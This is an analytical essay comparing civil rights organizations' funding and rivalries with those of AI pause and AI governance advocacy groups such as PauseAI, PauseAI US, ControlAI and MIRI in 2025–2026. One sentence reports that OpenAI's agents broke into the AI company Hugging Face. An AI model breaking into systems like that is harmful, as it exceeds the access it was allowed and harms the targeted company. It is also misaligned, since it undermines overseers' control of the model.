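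The public mostly credited King. Joseph Rauh, a lawyer who lobbied alongside Wilkins, thought King's protests had changed public opinion and Wilkins was the one who could turn that change into laws. Ryan (2009), in *Leading from the Back*, quotes Rauh and argues that historians have neglected Wilkins, who often appears in their books only as a contrast to more charismatic leaders. Wilkins's neglect complicates Meyer's argument that the accepted story favors moderate organizations that survive. The NAACP outlasted SNCC and could still answer reporters' calls, but its leader received far less attention than King.

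### Where the money went after 1965

In 1966, SNCC and CORE both endorsed Black Power, which for many members meant that Black people should control their own organizations and stop treating integration as the main goal. SNCC had come out against the Vietnam War that January, and in December it voted to exclude its remaining white members.

The American sociologist Herbert Haines examined how the radicalization of some groups affected donations in a 1984 article, "Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights," and later in a book. He compiled data on seven organizations' income from outside supporters. The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957 on, while that of SNCC and CORE generally fell after 1965. The total for the movement rose sharply during the 1960s. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money, because donors alarmed by militancy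 gave more to groups they found acceptable. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect.

A critical review in Southern Changes points out that 46 percent of the outside income in Haines's figures is either estimated or missing. This probably doesn't account for the whole of the dramatic rise in income, but it does more to weaken the argument about causes, which depends on whether moderates' income rose just after radical events or some time before them.

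Several other explanations fit the same totals. Riots in American cities from 1964 on may have frightened donors more than anything SNCC said. Laws passed in 1964 and 1965 created new rights to enforce, which suited the Legal Defense Fund's lawyers. Foundations and companies were also giving more to charity in general, and the Urban League was an easy choice for them because it ran job training and already had the Rockefellers' support. Some of the moderates' gain may also have been money that donors moved from SNCC and CORE.

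Records of individual donors would help separate these explanations. If Haines is right, many of the moderates' new donors should have given little to civil rights before and begun giving soon after militant speeches or protests. If donors were only switching organizations, the Urban League's new donors should have previously given to SNCC. If riots mattered most, giving should have risen after riots even when the radical organizations were quiet.

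SNCC and CORE kept their new positions while donors left, which suggests conviction, but they may have been competing for Black members instead of white donors. Meier wrote in 1963 that CORE had learned it needed Black leaders to attract many Black people, and that it gained far more Black support after choosing Farmer in 1961. SNCC already kept its distance from a mostly white student group in the North, even though northern white students were paying many of its bills. A group could therefore gain followers and lose income by becoming more militant.

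### Did variety help the movement?

Olzak and Ryo tested whether the movement benefited from having organizations with different goals and tactics. They used Minkoff's directory data, which cover 292 national Black organizations between 1955 and 1988 and list 23 kinds of goals and 51 kinds of tactics. They measured the variety of goals or tactics as 1 minus a Herfindahl index, which gives the chance that two organizations picked at random differ. For four groups, the score is 0 if they all file lawsuits and 0.75 if each uses a different tactic.

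The variety of goals and tactics first rose with the number of organizations and then fell. Variety peaked at about 127 organizations for goals and 108 for tactics, which fits the idea that newcomers add something new until the field becomes crowded.

When goals were more varied, more protests followed the next year. An increase of 0.01 in the index, which is substantial because an index of this kind moves slowly, went with roughly twice as many protests. More varied tactics had no clear effect on protest. Unlike more varied goals, they went with a larger budget for the federal Commission on Civil Rights, which studied discrimination and investigated complaints.

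Olzak and Ryo suggest that new goals attract new kinds of participants, while officials pay more attention to what organizations actually do. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results. Each analysis also uses only 32 to 34 yearly observations. More variety also followed protest, so the influence probably ran in both directions. The commission's budget is a limited measure of success for a movement that won the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act.

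Their results support having different organizations, but they don't address whether quarrels between them help, because the index would be the same if the NAACP and CORE had gladly shared the credit for Louisville. In practice, the groups' differences were hard to separate from their quarrels in the early 1960s. SNCC's willingness to take risks, King's fame and the NAACP's money made the groups useful to one another, but also gave each a reason to think the others were living off its work.

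### Private letters and public attacks

Wilkins's 1960 letter to King is good evidence that rivals could argue bitterly in private and keep working together. He told King that a split would delight their shared enemies, and the two organizations were still cooperating three years later. Lawson's criticism had been public, as was Wilkins's complaint of 1963, which did no obvious damage, since the NAACP joined the council and the march within weeks.

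In June 1966, after a gunman wounded James Meredith on his one-man march through Mississippi, the organizations met to plan how to continue it. Wilkins and Whitney Young of the Urban League went home after a hostile meeting with Stokely Carmichael, SNCC's new chairman. Carmichael then made "Black Power" the slogan of the march, and in July Wilkins told the NAACP's convention that the slogan amounted to a Ku Klux Klan in reverse. After these attacks, the organizations never again cooperated as they had in 1963.

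The private quarrel of 1960 was over who deserved credit for work that both sides wanted done, and leaders could settle an argument about bail money at a meeting in Atlanta. In 1966 the two sides disagreed about whether integration was still the goal and whether white people belonged in the movement, and even a tactful letter probably would not have settled that disagreement. The public insults surely made reconciliation harder too, since a leader who has compared an ally to the Klan in front of his own members cannot easily share a platform with that ally the next month.

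## How AI pause groups and AI governance groups divide roles, audiences and money

Unlike the civil rights organizations, which by 1966 disagreed about their goal, the groups that campaign about the dangers of advanced AI still largely agree on what they fear. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, a system that would surpass human abilities, and these groups think the companies could lose control of it, with results as bad as human extinction. The groups differ over what to demand, whom to persuade and how.

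Pause advocates are groups whose main public demand is a halt to the development of the most advanced AI systems. Governance-focused groups work mainly through policy research, briefings, standards and legislation. Some governance-focused groups also want a pause, so the labels are a better guide to a group's methods than to its staff's beliefs.

### The groups in late 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a temporary pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, started PauseAI that year as an online chat server. PauseAI says it was legally founded on February 13, 2024.

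ControlAI also began in 2023, as an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture. It runs advertising campaigns and lobbies legislators but does not hold demonstrations, according to *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, a late 2025 overview from the news site Transformer. The guide is useful, but Transformer discloses ties to two organizations it covers. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also the main funder of AI safety work, and FLI funds Transformer's publisher.

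| Group | Main demand | Main methods | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A pause under a binding treaty | Local chapters, protests, letters to representatives | Citizens in more than 15 countries |
| PauseAI US | A pause | Volunteers' visits to congressional offices, social media | American voters, Congress, AI company staff |
| Stop AI | No human-level AI | Blockades and other civil disobedience | AI companies |
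| Stop The AI Race | A US-China treaty against superintelligence | Rallies | The two governments |
| ControlAI | Government action on extinction risk | Briefings, advertising | Legislators |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | An international agreement to halt development | Draft treaties, briefings, a bestselling book | Officials and general readers |
| FLI | A pause, in its 2023 letter | Open letters, grants | Experts and policymakers |
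| Center for AI Safety | A coordinated global slowdown | Expert statements, campaigns with online creators | Experts and the creators' followers |
| Public First Action | Safeguards and transparency | Money for election campaigns | Voters and candidates |

PauseAI and PauseAI US are legally separate, have different leaders, and have fallen out in public. PauseAI is a federation of national chapters, including those in Britain, France and Germany, and a small global team coordinates them.

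### Why Stop AI is separate

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI told Transformer that they did so because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. In February 2025 police arrested Reichstadter and two others after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

PauseAI has an interest in presenting itself as the group that said no, but its account fits what each organization has done since. The separation also protects PauseAI. In November 2025 OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices over threats from someone linked to Stop AI. Stop AI said that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague, and that it had warned the authorities. PauseAI US could say that it had never worked with Stop AI. The separation was not complete, though, because PauseAI had organized a protest with the accused member the year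 before.

### PauseAI's argument for its niche

By mid-2026 PauseAI was running out of money, and two of its leaders, Da Rui and Fournes, published a long appeal to donors titled *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. The appeal begins with an imaginary member of the European Parliament who gets an excellent briefing from a ControlAI policy expert. She believes most of it but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting a growing industry and none of her voters has ever written to her about AI.

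PauseAI proposes to supply the voters. Its leaders list five conditions for a pause:

1. a public mandate that makes signing a treaty politically rewarding;
2. agreement among elites that pausing is responsible;
3. political will in several major powers;
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
5. the ability to turn a sudden event into political action.

They say PauseAI can help with the first, third and fifth, and leave the other two mostly to experts and policy organizations.

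Da Rui and Fournes describe this division of labor with four roles from Bill Moyer, an American activist who thought that movements stall when one role is missing or crowds out the rest. The Citizen understands the problem and treats concern about it as normal. The Reformer works inside institutions, and they place ControlAI and MIRI in this role. The Rebel forces an issue onto the agenda through defiance. PauseAI claims the role of Change Agent, who organizes citizens into a force that politicians notice. Da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI's protests are meant to show how many people care and how seriously, although many people would call the group a Rebel for holding them.

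This is a claim to a niche, and it also draws on Tilly's idea of WUNC (worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment). In their version, the mass of supporters provides the last three, while experienced volunteers who meet politicians in person provide most of the worthiness. Wouters and Walgrave's experiment gives them some support on numbers and unity, but not on commitment.

The direct evidence from da Rui and Fournes is thinner. At a conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. She may have meant it, or she may have been refusing politely. Moyer's scheme can't settle the matter either, and da Rui and Fournes themselves call it a heuristic.

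### What readers objected to

The appeal was posted on two online forums that AI safety researchers and donors read. One reader thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not donated because PauseAI does not operate in the United States or China, where the most advanced AI is developed. He guessed that a treaty was three times as likely to succeed if it started with American policymakers as with Australian ones, but admitted he had no evidence for that number. Australian volunteers replied that a coalition of smaller countries could offer terms that neither power would see as surrender.

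Others worried that industry or politicians might capture a large movement and redirect its political energy, for instance into rules that protect the biggest companies. PauseAI guards against this by licensing its name to chapters. They choose their own activities but may not contradict PauseAI's core positions, and the global team can revoke the license. The worry has some basis, since one PauseAI Australia director estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. One reader who had attended PauseAI's London march complained that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned extinction.

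The most probing objection came from a member of CeSIA, a French AI safety center, who agreed with most of the appeal but pointed out that the American government had recently banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without any visible public campaign. PauseAI conceded that officials sometimes act without organized voters. It narrowed its claim to binding, lasting, internationally coordinated measures, and argued that one executive can undo what another did overnight.

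Both sides can find support in that autumn's events. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and in September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. Zvi, who had reviewed many of these groups for donors in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), now quoted MIRI's Nate Soares in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* on how eager lawmakers had become. Soares had planned to meet one member of Congress, but about six came and asked how much time was left, though no mass organization had sent them. But a frightened legislator who asks for a briefing has not yet voted for anything, and PauseAI's claim is about what happens when industry lobbyists arrive later.

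### How PauseAI has paid for its work

PauseAI says it has operated on less than $600,000 since 2023, or under $200,000 a year. When the CeSIA member wondered why FLI's statements attract so many more signatures, PauseAI replied that FLI spent $17 million in 2024 and that ControlAI's budget was about ten times PauseAI's. These figures come from a competitor, and some of FLI's spending may have gone to grants, but the gap is large enough to explain some of the difference in signatures.

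According to the appeal, PauseAI's money would last until October 2026. The group sought $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, or about $3.5 million to expand in every area.

The chapters had also begun to look for money. PauseAI's global team had paid all of the British chapter's costs, about £100,000 a year, but planned to stop at the end of June. *One year of PauseAI UK* explains that chapters were becoming separate legal entities that raise their own funds. By the time of an update, individuals had given the British chapter about £5,000. The French chapter was doing better, with more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll. Raising its own funds protects a chapter if the global team runs out of money, but it also means that more PauseAI organizations are seeking funding, and some of them will write to the same donors.

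PauseAI US competes for those donors too. It had three employees in 2026 and described its budget as a shoestring. A reader commented on PauseAI's appeal that he might give to PauseAI US instead, because most of his charitable money was in an account suited to American tax-exempt organizations. The development director of PauseAI US replied and invited him to talk. Tax status, his reason for considering PauseAI US, had earlier helped separate the NAACP from its Legal Defense Fund.

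PauseAI remained active after October. Boero (2026) reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* that its French chapter had called a march for November 14 from the American embassy to the Chinese one. Fournes was still speaking as PauseAI's head in Sabah's *Yapay zeka uzmanından dünyayı sarsacak uyarı*, and Shapira (2026) advertised a London march by the British chapter for November 21 in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*. These reports don't show whether PauseAI had found a new grant, because chapters with their own money can hold marches and Fournes once worked for PauseAI unpaid for two years.

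### What the large funders support

Supporters of grassroots work think the big funders have neglected it. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) wrote that grassroots groups are very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety, and that a shortage of money can make them too cautious to act even when they have a good opportunity. Gates had founded an advocacy group, Humans in Control, and so knew the problem firsthand but was not a neutral judge of it.

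A pause group could lose out on a grant because the people assessing applications lack time, even if none of them objects to pausing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks outside recommenders to assess applications. Zvi, who has been a recommender three times, struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021. There were plenty in 2024, and by 2025 many strong groups were outgrowing what the fund could support. He did not have time to investigate them all properly, so he relied on rules of thumb. A protest movement's results are harder to check quickly than a research paper, so hurried recommenders may favor researchers without intending to.

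Coefficient Giving's recent Project Tailwind, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, invites founders to start organizations for technical AI safety and the infrastructure around it. A team can get up to $2 million to develop an idea, more than three times what PauseAI says it has spent since 2023, and up to $20 million to build an organization. Protest groups fall outside that description, but one call for proposals isn't enough to establish whether Coefficient Giving thinks protest is harmful, less effective than research, or someone else's job. ControlAI devotes more than 500 words of its strategy document to criticizing Coefficient Giving, so resentment of the funder's choices extends beyond protest groups.

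Money also changes what a group does. With $1 million a year, PauseAI would hire a policy director. With $3.5 million, it would also pay for advertising and add senior public affairs staff in places such as Britain and the European Union. ControlAI already does similar work. PauseAI can therefore best claim a distinct role while its budget is small, and a funder who helped it grow might create a competitor for another group the funder already supports.

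### The political committees

The newest organizations spend money on elections. In the United States, a super PAC can spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising but must name its donors, while some nonprofits may keep theirs secret. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action, one such nonprofit, funds three super PACs, one of them nonpartisan, one for Democrats and one for Republicans. The network therefore divides its audience by party without splitting into rival organizations.

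Public First Action's only named donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million on the condition that none of it influence federal elections. At least $5.5 million more reached the super PACs from donors the group has not named. Transformer found this odd for an organization that lists transparency as its top priority.

Pro-safety political committees handle far larger sums than the pause groups do. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in mid-October that Public First had just given $3 million to a committee backing one candidate, Scott Wiener. Two newer safety committees, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, had announced $4 million in spending and $1.65 million in new donations. All three opposed Leading the Future, a committee that had launched with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation but had recently stopped attracting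 donations.

The committees and the pause groups seldom compete directly for the same money. Anthropic builds the kind of system that pause advocates want to halt, and PauseAI US tells the company's employees that their work is wrong, so neither is likely to donate to the other's cause. One reader of PauseAI's appeal was looking for groups that Anthropic's newly rich employees would not fund, so that his own gift would matter more.

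Rivalry may be closer among the groups that can take such money. In July 2026, Leicht argued in *The Flood* that a handful of advocacy organizations in Washington were positioned to receive donations from AI employees and had "every incentive to guard their turf." This prediction from incentives is plausible, but he would need examples of groups blocking newcomers to show that it had happened.

### How far the roles overlap

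The groups do divide some of the work. PauseAI's British chapter generally leaves treaty wording to MIRI, ControlAI does not hold marches, and PauseAI refuses to break the law. These differences have lasted for years, and each spares some group from having to learn another's specialty.

But nearly every group also does some of the other groups' work. PauseAI's German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the national parliament, and its British chapter has helped write speeches for a parliamentary debate and proposed amendments to a bill. MIRI, a Reformer in PauseAI's scheme, has promised to hold a march on Washington if 100,000 people sign up. The Center for AI Safety also organizes citizens. In October 2026 it backed a campaign in which online creators with a combined 300 million subscribers asked followers to sign a call for a global slowdown, and it plans to deliver the signatures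 to legislators.

The demand for a halt no longer separates pause groups from governance groups either. Common Dreams' *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* announces a suit in which the consumer organization Public Citizen and three other nonprofits ask a California court to freeze development of the most advanced AI systems. Groups with different methods can also sign the same text, as PauseAI, ControlAI and FLI did with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026.

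When richer organizations adopt a popular demand, the group that made it first can lose what set it apart. PauseAI still has its chapters, which are harder to copy than a slogan. A creator's followers can sign a statement in seconds, but most will never visit a legislator or train another volunteer.

It is less certain whether the chapters reach anyone new. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a Stop The AI Race protest in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly male and nearly all white, with signs few outsiders would have understood. Eight months later, after a summer of alarming news about AI, the same group drew about 150 people to OpenAI's headquarters, according to Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026). If pause groups recruit mainly from people who already follow AI safety, they share an audience with the governance-focused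 groups, even if their tactics differ.

Da Rui and Fournes accept that PauseAI could do harm by taking money that would do more good elsewhere, and propose monitoring whether its donations come from the same pool that funds other valuable work. This is a good test, and the groups could apply it to members as well as money. They could start by asking the hundred or so people who pay dues to PauseAI France whether they had previously given to an AI safety organization.

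## Public disputes between AI pause advocates and governance-focused groups

Groups that campaign about advanced AI draw on many of the same supporters, and much of their arguing happens on forums they all read. They disagree over laws that would limit AI development without halting it, and over how to treat AI company employees. Most of those involved believe AI could kill everyone, so they tend to see tactical mistakes as very serious.

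### Why some supporters of a pause avoid PauseAI

In 2025 a computer science student asked on one of these forums why so many people who wanted to slow AI down would not publicly support PauseAI. The student thought that if a pause was much more popular than the organization, somebody should fix that.

Some of the replies concerned proposals on PauseAI's website. One proposal was to require government approval for every training run above a certain size, such as a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Another was to bar models expected to score above 86 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, unless someone could guarantee their safety. A critic pointed out that one person could train a billion-parameter model, and that many models had already passed 86 percent without doing any harm. A defender answered that studies of protest give little reason to think a few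 weak claims on a website would make a campaign backfire.

Others were more worried about how they would look. One supporter admitted that defending PauseAI US made him feel silly, because standing in the street with a sign lacks the prestige of writing a long policy report. Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, has said that prominent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI to protect their middle-ground position. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account, describes the strategy as more reasonable than expected, so some of the reluctance may come from not knowing what the groups do.

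Some people also doubted that a pause would work. One feared that stopping the companies would move the most advanced research into secret military programs. Another said he would be overjoyed if all AI research went underground, because small teams that can't share their results make slow progress.

Perhaps no organization could satisfy the student. "Slow AI down" is popular partly because it is vague. A group that campaigns for it has to choose a size limit, a method and a tone, and each choice will put off some people who like the idea.

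### Do weaker laws lead to a halt or replace it?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither law limits how capable a system may become.

Governance-focused advocates can argue that a halt would require officials who know what AI companies are building and have the power to inspect it, and that reporting laws begin to give officials that knowledge and power. Such laws are also easier to pass. One participant in the 2025 debate noted that opponents find it hard to attack "basic reporting and transparency," but can easily portray anyone who has asked for a pause as wanting to destroy America's technological lead.

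Pause advocates can reply that a company could obey every reporting rule and still build a system that nobody can control. A legislator who has passed a reporting law can also tell worried voters that the problem is being handled. And if every respectable group asks only for what seems achievable, a halt will continue to look unrealistic. Another participant thought an expert would lose little credibility by calling a pause the best policy while admitting that it was not yet politically viable.

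Two people can agree about the dangers of AI and still disagree about a reporting law because they differ on how likely a halt to development is. Suppose both think that unrestricted development has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, that the law would reduce this to 18 percent, and that a halt would remove the danger. If one of them thinks a halt has a 30 percent chance without the law, she puts the overall risk at 0.7 × 20, or 14 percent. She should oppose the law if she expects it to lower the chance of a halt below about 22 percent, because the overall risk would then exceed 14 percent. If the other thinks a halt has only a 10 percent chance without the law, he puts the overall risk at 18 percent. For him, the law is no worse than doing nothing, even if it makes a halt impossible.

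Nobody has good evidence on whether reporting laws make a halt more or less likely. An anecdote from 2026 suggests that asking for a halt doesn't necessarily prevent smaller steps. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Liron Shapira, an interviewer who volunteers for PauseAI US, describes calls with senior congressional staff. At first the staff told the volunteers that a treaty was out of the question. A few weeks later, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned with a public warning, the staff asked how much money the government's AI safety institute should get, and the volunteers told them to spend more than Britain's 85 million. A pause advocate could be pleased with that conversation or complain that the staff had changed the subject from a treaty to a budget.

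Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that people who join a movement commit themselves to specific demands, so a later change of goals feels like betrayal and often splits the movement. Fournes thinks this rigidity protects a movement, because politicians and companies will find it harder to capture one built around a single precise demand. He also expects people who understand the danger to support lesser measures, such as an international AI agency.

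### Working for the companies

Holly Elmore, the founder and executive director of PauseAI US, led the first American PauseAI protest in 2023. Many of her public disputes have been with effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. In June 2025 she wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* that many effective altruists were afraid to oppose AI companies because they might lose the legitimacy they gained from associating with those companies.

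Elmore's criticism became more personal that November, when Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who had worked at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, announced that he was joining Anthropic. *The moral critic of the AI industry* says that she publicly accused him of abandoning his principles. In a mid-2026 interview, Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she said that nobody could both be serious about safety and work at Anthropic.

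Staff at a funder who hope to work at AI companies later may hesitate to support groups that attack those companies. Carlsmith's move from a funder to a company can raise this concern regardless of his character, but it is not evidence that this has happened.

The case for joining an AI company is that it will build its systems anyway, and safety researchers there may find dangerous behavior before it hurts anyone. They can also publish evidence that pause advocates can show to politicians. The case against is that their presence makes the company look responsible, while their salaries and friendships make it harder for them to speak up. One participant in *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* objected on moral grounds that some people take a salary from the companies despite thinking there is a double-digit chance that those companies will kill everyone. Another participant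 wasn't ready to agree but thought Elmore might basically be right.

In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a former OpenAI employee agreed with Elmore about courage and said the companies had made it fashionable to race ahead and unfashionable to mention that everyone might die. A technical researcher was also disappointed by how closely effective altruists worked with the companies, but he said he still worked with those companies when it improved safety.

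Both sides could cite the events of 2026 in their favor. Coxon's warning had its effect because he had worked at Anthropic, which supports the view that it helps to have worried people inside AI companies. But according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), an Anthropic employee responded to his posts in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." If so, his colleagues had already shared his fears, but the public heard them only after he left.

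### Whether to name wrongdoers

PauseAI US's critics generally accept that AI companies deserve criticism but object to Elmore's judgments of particular people, some of whom work on AI safety and consider themselves her allies. She has also argued that AI developers should face criminal trials, which she has compared with the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders.

According to one critic's summary, her reasons are that this is an emergency, that polite criticism is too easy to ignore, that an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that harsh criticism brings in donations and recruits. Her defenders add an argument about honesty. They say it is strange to discuss someone's work over dinner as a difference of opinion if you believe it could kill everyone, and that the public may conclude from such politeness that you don't believe it. Some also think a lasting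 halt will need a taboo against building superintelligence, and that people won't treat the work as shameful until somebody starts calling it shameful.

Those who disagree mostly base their arguments on what the movement needs. They say a safety researcher who expects pause advocates to put him on trial if they win has little reason to share his findings with them now. People are also more likely to leave a company if they are offered a respectable way out than if they are told it is too late. And outsiders can check whether a company broke a promise more easily than they can check what its chief executive feels about humanity, so one commenter suggested that organizations stick to facts and leave judgments of character to individuals.

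The two sides disagreed about whether a call for trials is a call for violence. One commenter argued that civilized countries use fair trials instead of violence. Others replied that building advanced AI was legal, and that the comparison with Nuremberg suggested punishment under retroactive laws.

Elmore may also have been willing to offend effective altruists because she expected little from them. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she describes a "donation election," in which forum users voted on how to divide a fund among charities. She spent a lot of time answering demanding questions and did well in the rankings, but PauseAI US got none of the fund. A few readers gave separately. She concluded that persuading that audience was no longer worth her time. An organization that has stopped seeking people's money loses less by attacking them, though its allies may still be asking them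 for support.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Goldman (2026) reported that Pause AI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect, a 20-year-old man, was not a member. The groups faced questions partly because of his activity on Discord, an online chat service.

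The article's headline referred to "Pause AI," and the photograph below it showed Elmore at a demonstration on Capitol Hill. The article thus associated PauseAI with Elmore, who does not lead it, during the worst publicity either PauseAI or her own group had faced.

After the attack, PauseAI condemned violence and also rejected personal attacks. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, it said that such attacks were unethical as well as bad tactics. It said that it wanted to include industry in the discussion along with citizens and politicians, and that several of its staff had left careers in AI. Its *Code of Conduct* also forbids members to call people names or single out individuals for ridicule.

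Transformer linked the suspect's motives to the same literature on extinction that had inspired Altman to help found OpenAI. If that link is right, a gentler tone towards AI developers would only partly solve the problem, because governance-focused groups also warn about extinction. Transformer suggested that the AI safety community had warned people before building a coalition that could turn their fear and anger into political action.

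### PauseAI's break with PauseAI US

PauseAI and PauseAI US had worked closely together. A PauseAI volunteer once described them as separate groups with many shared members, and said PauseAI US specialized in Washington and in protests against AI companies. In early 2026, PauseAI's website still listed Elmore as a national chapter leader.

By that summer, PauseAI's connection to PauseAI US was making it harder to raise money. In their appeal to donors, da Rui and Fournes distinguished the two groups only in a brief note at the top. A commenter replied that this was not nearly enough, and that donors could not judge PauseAI without understanding what the American group had done.

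By early September PauseAI's leaders had published a letter withdrawing their endorsement of PauseAI US. They wrote that they supported pointing out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character, which they considered incompatible with their commitment to nonviolence. They also objected on strategic grounds, because they believed that the AI safety community was beginning to favor a pause and wanted to make it easy for people to change their minds.

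Many readers who disliked Elmore's methods also disliked this reasoning. They thought it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence, since people have to judge character to decide whom to trust with dangerous technology, and actions are some of the best evidence of character. Some wondered why a popular movement needed to bring AI companies into negotiations at all. A more sympathetic reader guessed that PauseAI objected to Elmore's conduct as a whole and had stated a general principle because a detailed list of complaints would have looked petty.

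The comments give some idea of how the shared name had hurt PauseAI. One commenter realized on reading the letter that he had disliked PauseAI for perhaps a year because of what the American group had done. Another proposed that a funder make a deal with Elmore, in which she would give the name to PauseAI and start a new organization with a more combative one. The NAACP and its Legal Defense Fund had also quarreled over a name that confused donors, but their work was becoming more similar, whereas PauseAI wanted people to see how it differed from the American group.

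In her October interview with Shapira, Elmore also stressed that the organization's full name was "PauseAI US" and that other countries had their own PauseAIs. Shapira links to an essay on infighting in whose title Elmore rejects the idea that rival groups in a movement should just get along.

### Marching and signing together

During the same period the groups cooperated on many things. In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The next month PauseAI told its supporters in *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* that the statement had reached 100,000 signatures. FLI had good relations with both sides of the later split. It gave PauseAI a grant in 2025 and published a profile of Elmore on its website.

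In February 2026 PauseAI organized a London march with Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. One of Pull the Plug's founders, Frieda Lurken, had also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated that 300 people attended at the peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Some marchers feared extinction, while others objected to AI's effects on art, jobs or thinking. Fournes told the marchers they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI should slow down. After the march, they discussed their fears in small groups, where the organizers welcomed disagreement.

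Their methods have since diverged. A newspaper report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* describes four members of Pull the Plug disrupting an industry dinner in October 2026 with a banner against the chip maker Nvidia. Morgan's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) notes that PauseAI does not allow this kind of direct action. Marching with Pull the Plug eight months earlier did not make PauseAI answerable for the disruption, as sharing a name might have.

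### When the companies called for a slowdown

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the American government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed.

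Pause advocates now had to decide whether these people were joining them or offering a weaker substitute. Shapira counted the employees who signed the letter among the prominent people coming around to his side. Elmore, in the same interview, insisted that a pause should come before any other step, because "you don't make the problem worse before you figure out your plan." To her, pacing would mean continuing to make the problem worse during the planning.

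Fournes responded to that month's events by urging people to drop everything and contact politicians and journalists. He wanted a treaty between the United States and China, and suggested that Britain host a summit to negotiate it. He also urged people to volunteer through existing organizations. This was generous, because his group was short of money and many of the volunteers would go to other groups.

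Asking governments for a treaty makes practical sense even if the executives are sincere. According to The Irish Times, the companies feared that an agreement among themselves to slow down could violate antitrust law, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to sell shares to the public within a year. Distrust of the executives extended beyond the pause groups. In Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group's director, Evan Greer, said that the industry could not regulate itself but that people should believe its warnings and demand strict regulation. A governance-focused group could have written nearly the same thing, which suggests that the executives' change of tone gave their critics something to agree on.

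### Credit for the state laws

Advocacy groups do not appear to have fought in public over credit for SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The most prominent claim to credit comes from legislators. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state laws jointly called them the strongest in the country. Groups may still have made rival claims in letters to donors, which outsiders seldom see.

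PauseAI shared the credit for an earlier victory, the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a federal bill. It wrote that its volunteers "and others" had contacted their senators.

People give different explanations for why Congress became interested in 2026. Zvi credits a book co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI with persuading Representative Greg Casar. Elmore thinks years of work built up pressure that Coxon's resignation released. Both explanations could be right, and neither rules out a contribution from the other group.

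### What best explains the disputes

The shared name is the best-supported explanation for why PauseAI felt it had to separate itself publicly from PauseAI US but could march with Pull the Plug, whose tactics were much further from its own. PauseAI's leaders mentioned the distinction between the two groups in their appeal, at least one reader had confused them, and Elmore was still correcting people in October.

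Zald and McCarthy's conjecture about differences in goals and methods fits the split between PauseAI and PauseAI US less well. Both groups want an international pause and avoid illegal action. They split over how to talk about people in the AI industry, so the case does not match Leicht's prediction that a movement would split when it changed its demands. But the two groups shared an audience, and PauseAI thought that Elmore was driving part of it away, which is close to the situation in which Zald and McCarthy expected hostility.

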